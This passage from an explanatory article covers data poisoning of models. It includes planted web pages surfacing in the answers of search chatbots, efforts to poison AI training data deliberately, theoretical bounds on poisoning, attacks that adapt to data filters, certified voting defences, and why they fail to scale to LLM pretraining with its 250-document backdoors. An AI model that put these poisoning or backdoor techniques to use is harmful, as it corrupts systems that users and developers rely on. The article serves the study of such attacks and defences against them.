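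In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version. They published one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, and in 42% when they excluded new sites that search engines had to discover unaided. Sceptical wording made little difference. When a chatbot cited the page or used its content, it added a warning only 27% of the time.

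These figures measure whether the page appeared, a looser standard than whether the chatbot endorsed it. Guerra and colleagues also assume that something has already led the user to ask about the attacker's chosen term, such as the name of an invented food supplement. Within those limits, the experiment supports the data-void explanation that one page can be enough when a search finds nothing better. The experiment excluded training-time poisoning.

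### Plans to poison models on purpose

Poison Fountain, a project The Register reported on in January 2026, tries to damage AI models through their training data. It asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to computer code containing deliberate errors. The report described no test on a trained model. Because general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, a very large amount of the code would probably have to get past the developers' filters.

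A 2025 opinion piece in C4ISRNET proposes that the United States pollute Chinese language models. It does not describe an actual operation or provide evidence of an effect on a trained model. Waight and colleagues' figures suggest that foreign text about China's leaders would have to compete with large amounts of state-scripted text on the same subject.

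## What can be proved about the limits of such attacks

An experiment can show that one attack works or that one defence stops it, but it cannot rule out a better attack. Mathematicians have proved some limits that hold for every possible attack or learning method. Most of these proofs concern systems far simpler than a language model.

### When the attacker writes inputs and labels

The classical limit assumes an attacker who also controls labels. In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner whose examples arrive one at a time. With probability η, an adversary replaces the next example with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. Suppose the developers want a model that errs on less than a share e of new inputs. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any learning task, no method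 can guarantee this unless

η < e / (1 + e).

For an error of 10%, the corrupted share must be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof that needs only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of an office's mail is newsletters and 10% is invoices. A spam filter is built to treat newsletters as legitimate, but has to learn from training data whether invoices are. The training data includes 1,000 honest messages, made up of 900 newsletters and 100 invoices, all labelled legitimate. The attacker adds 100 invoices labelled spam, so the data contains 100 invoices with each label. If invoices were spam, the honest ones would be labelled spam, the attacker would label theirs legitimate, and the training data would be the same. More data in the same proportions would not help the filter distinguish the two cases, and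 a wrong choice would misclassify 10% of the mail.

A filter that tosses a coin for each invoice would be wrong on only 5% of the mail. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) gives a higher limit for methods that can use chance this way. The limit is 2e/(1 + 2e), or 16.7% for an error of 10%.

Kearns and Li also proved a partial converse. If the learner chooses from a finite list of rules that includes the true one, and the corrupted share is below e/4, the learner can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. With enough data, that rule will very probably have an error below e. But searching the whole list may take too long to be practical. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), their general method for fast learners tolerates a corrupted share of only about log(s)/s,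 where s is roughly the number of examples the learner would need without corruption. If s is 1,000, that is about 0.7%.

The attacker's power in these proofs comes largely from choosing the input. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change labels, but only on honest examples picked at random. If one of the rules the learner can choose from is exactly right, the learner can tolerate any rate of such changes below 50%, given enough data. Neither result covers an attacker who controls only the inputs while a careful annotator labels them.

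The bound also concerns average error, so a model can satisfy it and still misclassify the one photograph the attacker cares about.

### Correct labels and one chosen input

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, turned the clean-label attack on a single target into a mathematical game:

1. The learner receives m honest examples, all labelled by a true rule that belongs to a known class of rules.
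2. Someone draws a test input x from the same source as the honest examples.
3. The attacker, who knows the true rule, the honest examples and x, adds as many examples as they like, all correctly labelled.
4. The learner trains on everything, and the attacker wins if it misclassifies x.

The attackable rate is the probability that the attacker can win on a randomly drawn x. Blum and colleagues call a class robustly learnable if some learner can make this rate as small as desired by collecting enough honest examples, whatever the true rule is and wherever the data come from.

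An attacker who adds only correctly labeled examples cannot raise the average error much if the learner picks a rule consistent with all its data. The rule must still fit the m honest examples, which keeps its overall error low, but the attacker may be able to choose which inputs it still gets wrong.

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The correct label for every number is negative, and the honest examples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. One learner picks the longest interval that contains no negative example, so it wrongly labels the numbers between 0.5 and 0.9 positive. An attacker who wants it to misclassify 0.95 adds nine correctly labeled negative examples that divide the gaps below 0.9 into pieces shorter than 0.1. The longest remaining gap runs from 0.9 to 1, so the learner now labels 0.95 positive.

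With many honest examples, even the longest gap is short, so this learner's ordinary error is low. But the attacker can do the same for any number outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100% if the inputs are spread continuously.

A more cautious learner picks the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or no interval if there are none. It never labels a negative number positive, and additional correct examples can only bring its interval closer to the true one, so the attacker cannot create a new error by adding them.

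### What protects a class, and why straight boundaries fail

The cautious learner labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does so. It works for any class of rules that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two rules' positive regions is also the positive region of some rule in the class. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

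Blum and colleagues found other protective properties. A class is safe if, whatever the data source, the rules that fit a large honest sample can disagree only on a small share of inputs, because the attacker can succeed only where they disagree. A class is also safe if its VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Threshold rules, which label everything above a cut-off positive, have a VC dimension of 1. For such a class, 2·ln(1/δ)/ε honest examples keep the attackable rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. About 600 are enough to keep it below 1% with 95% probability, however many correct examples the attacker adds.

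Blum and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or flat surface, are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions, although they are easy to learn from honest data. In their example, a flat surface passes half a unit from the centre of a ball with a radius of 1. All the honest examples are positive and lie on the circle that the surface cuts on the ball.

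To attack a point x on the circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x. Every other point on the second circle is on the negative side of the true surface, so the attacker can add points from it with correct negative labels. The training data then contain a positive circle and a negative circle that meet at x. Two linear rules fit these data equally well, but one labels x positive and the other labels it negative. Because the situation is symmetrical, no learner can do better than guess the label of x, even with more honest points.

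This example relies on data that lies exactly on the boundary. If there is a margin, an empty strip between the classes, linear classifiers become robustly learnable, but the number of honest examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even one poison can be enough against a support vector machine, a standard linear method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes. In the worst case that Blum and colleagues constructed for n dimensions, such a learner needs at least

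e^(n/128) / (768·ε)

honest examples to keep the average attackable rate at ε or below (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). For n = 2,048 and ε = 1%, that is about 1.2 million examples.

Shafahi and colleagues' network also had 2,048 features in its last layer, and adding one correctly labelled poison to 1,800 honest images made it misclassify the target every time. In theory, this may be because honest examples leave most directions uncovered in a space with that many dimensions, so one well-placed example can tilt the boundary towards the target. The theory does not prove that their attack had to succeed, because the 1.2 million figure comes from an artificial data source and a different training method.

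### Honest data with wrong labels

The game assumes that the true rule explains every honest label. Real annotators make mistakes, and Blum and colleagues left out data with such mistakes because it is unclear what a "clean" label would mean there. In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) proposes a definition and proves a first result.

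Heinzler builds on a 2023 paper by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty, in which the learner classifies inputs one at a time, may answer "don't know", and receives the label after each answer. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on honest inputs, but not for abstaining on inputs the attacker injected. It is never told which inputs were injected.

Suppose a learner of threshold rules has seen that 3 is negative and 7 is positive. It can answer with certainty below 3 and above 7, and abstain in between. If the next input is 5, the learner abstains, and the correct label then narrows the uncertain range, whether the input was honest or injected. With noisy labels, a single mistake, such as a negative label on 9, could lead the learner to rule out the true cut-off, so it needs a rule for how much evidence to require before updating the range. Heinzler proves guarantees for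 threshold rules when each label has the same chance of being wrong. These guarantees do not cover linear classifiers or neural networks.

### Attacks that adapt to data cleaning

Many developers try to remove poison by filtering out examples that look unusual before training. An attacker who expects this can look for the set of poisons P that minimizes the attacker's score G while ensuring that every example in P passes the filter.

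For example, suppose 97 honest readings average 0 and a filter removes any reading above 10. Three poisoned readings of 1,000 would raise the average to 30, but the filter removes them. Three readings of 9.9 pass the filter and raise the average to about 0.3. The filter removes most of the attacker's influence in this case, but in an email or photograph with thousands of features, small permitted changes to many features can add up to a large effect.

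Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They also placed the poisons close together, so that filters looking for isolated examples would miss them. Such poisons can also shift the statistics that a filter uses to define normal data. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters, while older attacks that didn't take the filters into account failed.

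Their attacker could choose labels and knew the honest data, so an attacker who controls only the inputs would probably achieve less. But a filter's success against existing attacks does not show how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it. This applies to SAGE and to Carlini's test for chains of unlabelled images.

### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence avoids this problem because its proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set among many models and let them vote:

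1. A fixed formula assigns each example to one of k groups. It uses only the example itself (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding an example never moves another one to a different group.
2. A separate model trains on each group. The developers fix the order of the data and the random starting values, so the same group always produces the same model.
3. All k models classify a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

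An inserted example enters only one group, so it can change at most one model and one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against any number of insertions up to

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

with one subtracted from the difference first if a tie would go to the runner-up.

Inserting a training example changes at most one model's vote. If 1,000 models vote 620 to 380, then 119 insertions can at worst make the vote 501 to 499, so they cannot change the result, even if the attacker knows the whole system and writes the labels. A 120th insertion could produce a tie. Deleting an example also changes at most one vote. Altering an honest example counts as both a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different group.

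This method lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a German collection of traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still guaranteed a correct result.

| Dataset (training images) | Models | Accuracy of one model, on average | Accuracy of the vote | Certified budget for half the test images |
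|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models cannot certify more than k/2 changes, so certifying a large number of changes requires many models. On MNIST, even models trained on 20 or 50 digits each are accurate enough for such a vote to work. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 makes each one so inaccurate that the vote certifies fewer changes.

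Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10, while many of the clean-label attacks on it used 50 to 500 poisoned images. The proof therefore does not cover those attacks for most test images. The defence may still be stronger than the proof shows, because the proof assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. But ordinary networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and few developers would accept 70% in exchange for protection against nine images.

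Levine and Feizi also report a version with much better figures. On CIFAR-10, it certifies half the test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. Every model in that version learns from all the images but only some of the labels, so the proof holds only if the images are trustworthy. It therefore doesn't cover an input-only attacker, who changes images but can't change labels.

The basic vote also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data. A patch that hides a stop sign's lettering might fool them without any poisoning.

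### Whether a better vote is possible

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several models, in a fixed pattern, which improves the certificates. Further changes to the vote may not help much. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples is enough for about N/n such models, so the number of poisons a vote can withstand is roughly proportional to N/n. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor, but this has not been proved. If it is correct, the main way to improve certificates is to find learners that need fewer examples.

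Blum and colleagues proved a related result for their clean-label game. If the attacker can add at most t examples, a majority vote among 10t + 1 models can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension d from roughly d·t/ε honest examples. With t = 5, there are 51 models, and the vote is wrong only if at least 26 of them are wrong. The attacker can affect only five models, so at least 21 unpoisoned models must also be wrong about the same input, which happens rarely if each has enough data.

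The number of poisoned examples these voting learners can withstand grows almost in proportion to the honest data. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise ordinary language models, even as the honest data grew. The two results are compatible because they concern different training methods.

### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for certifying ordinary training, without the changes that voting requires. The method writes the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Some of its variables must be whole numbers, such as one that is 1 if the attacker alters a particular example and 0 otherwise. If the solver finishes, it has found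 an attack and proved that no other attack within the budget does more harm.

The researchers tested models with a single linear layer and a time limit of one hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training examples | Input features | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two kinds of flower) | 80 | 4 | Replace up to 8 examples with any input and label |
| Halfmoons (artificial points) | 100 | 9 | Flip labels |
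| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | Shift the target values of up to 50 examples |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove that it had found the best attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still produced a valid limit on the damage, but the true worst case might be milder. On the diabetes data, the best attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

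The method can also model an attacker who alters inputs and leaves labels correct, but none of these tests limited the attacker to this. Each certificate applies only to one set of starting values and one order of the training data, so a developer who retrains with different random choices needs a new one. Older methods that compute rougher limits work on larger models, but in these tests they could not guarantee that even one test prediction would remain correct.

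### The distance to language-model pretraining

None of these guarantees comes close to covering the pretraining of a large language model. Exact certification has been demonstrated on linear models with at most ten input features and 320 examples. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

Voting has no built-in size limit, but it scales poorly. To certify a prediction against 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters. A vote among 500 such models would be a poor substitute for the single 13-billion-parameter model that the full dataset could train.

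A certificate also covers only one prediction. A chatbot that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 predictions, and each would need a large enough lead in votes. Many words can reasonably follow a given sentence, so models trained on unpoisoned data would often split their votes and leave the top choice with a small lead or none.

In practice, such a vote might resist far more poison than can be certified. If 250 poisoned documents were spread over 500 models, most models would receive one or none. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in any model they trained, so an attacker would probably need many documents for each of several hundred models. No experiment described here has tested this on language models, and the loss of quality would remain.

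Kearns and Li's bound applies at any scale, but it rules out very little here. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, and at that share the bound permits an average error of about 0.00016%. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model with an average error that low could still produce gibberish every time the trigger appears.
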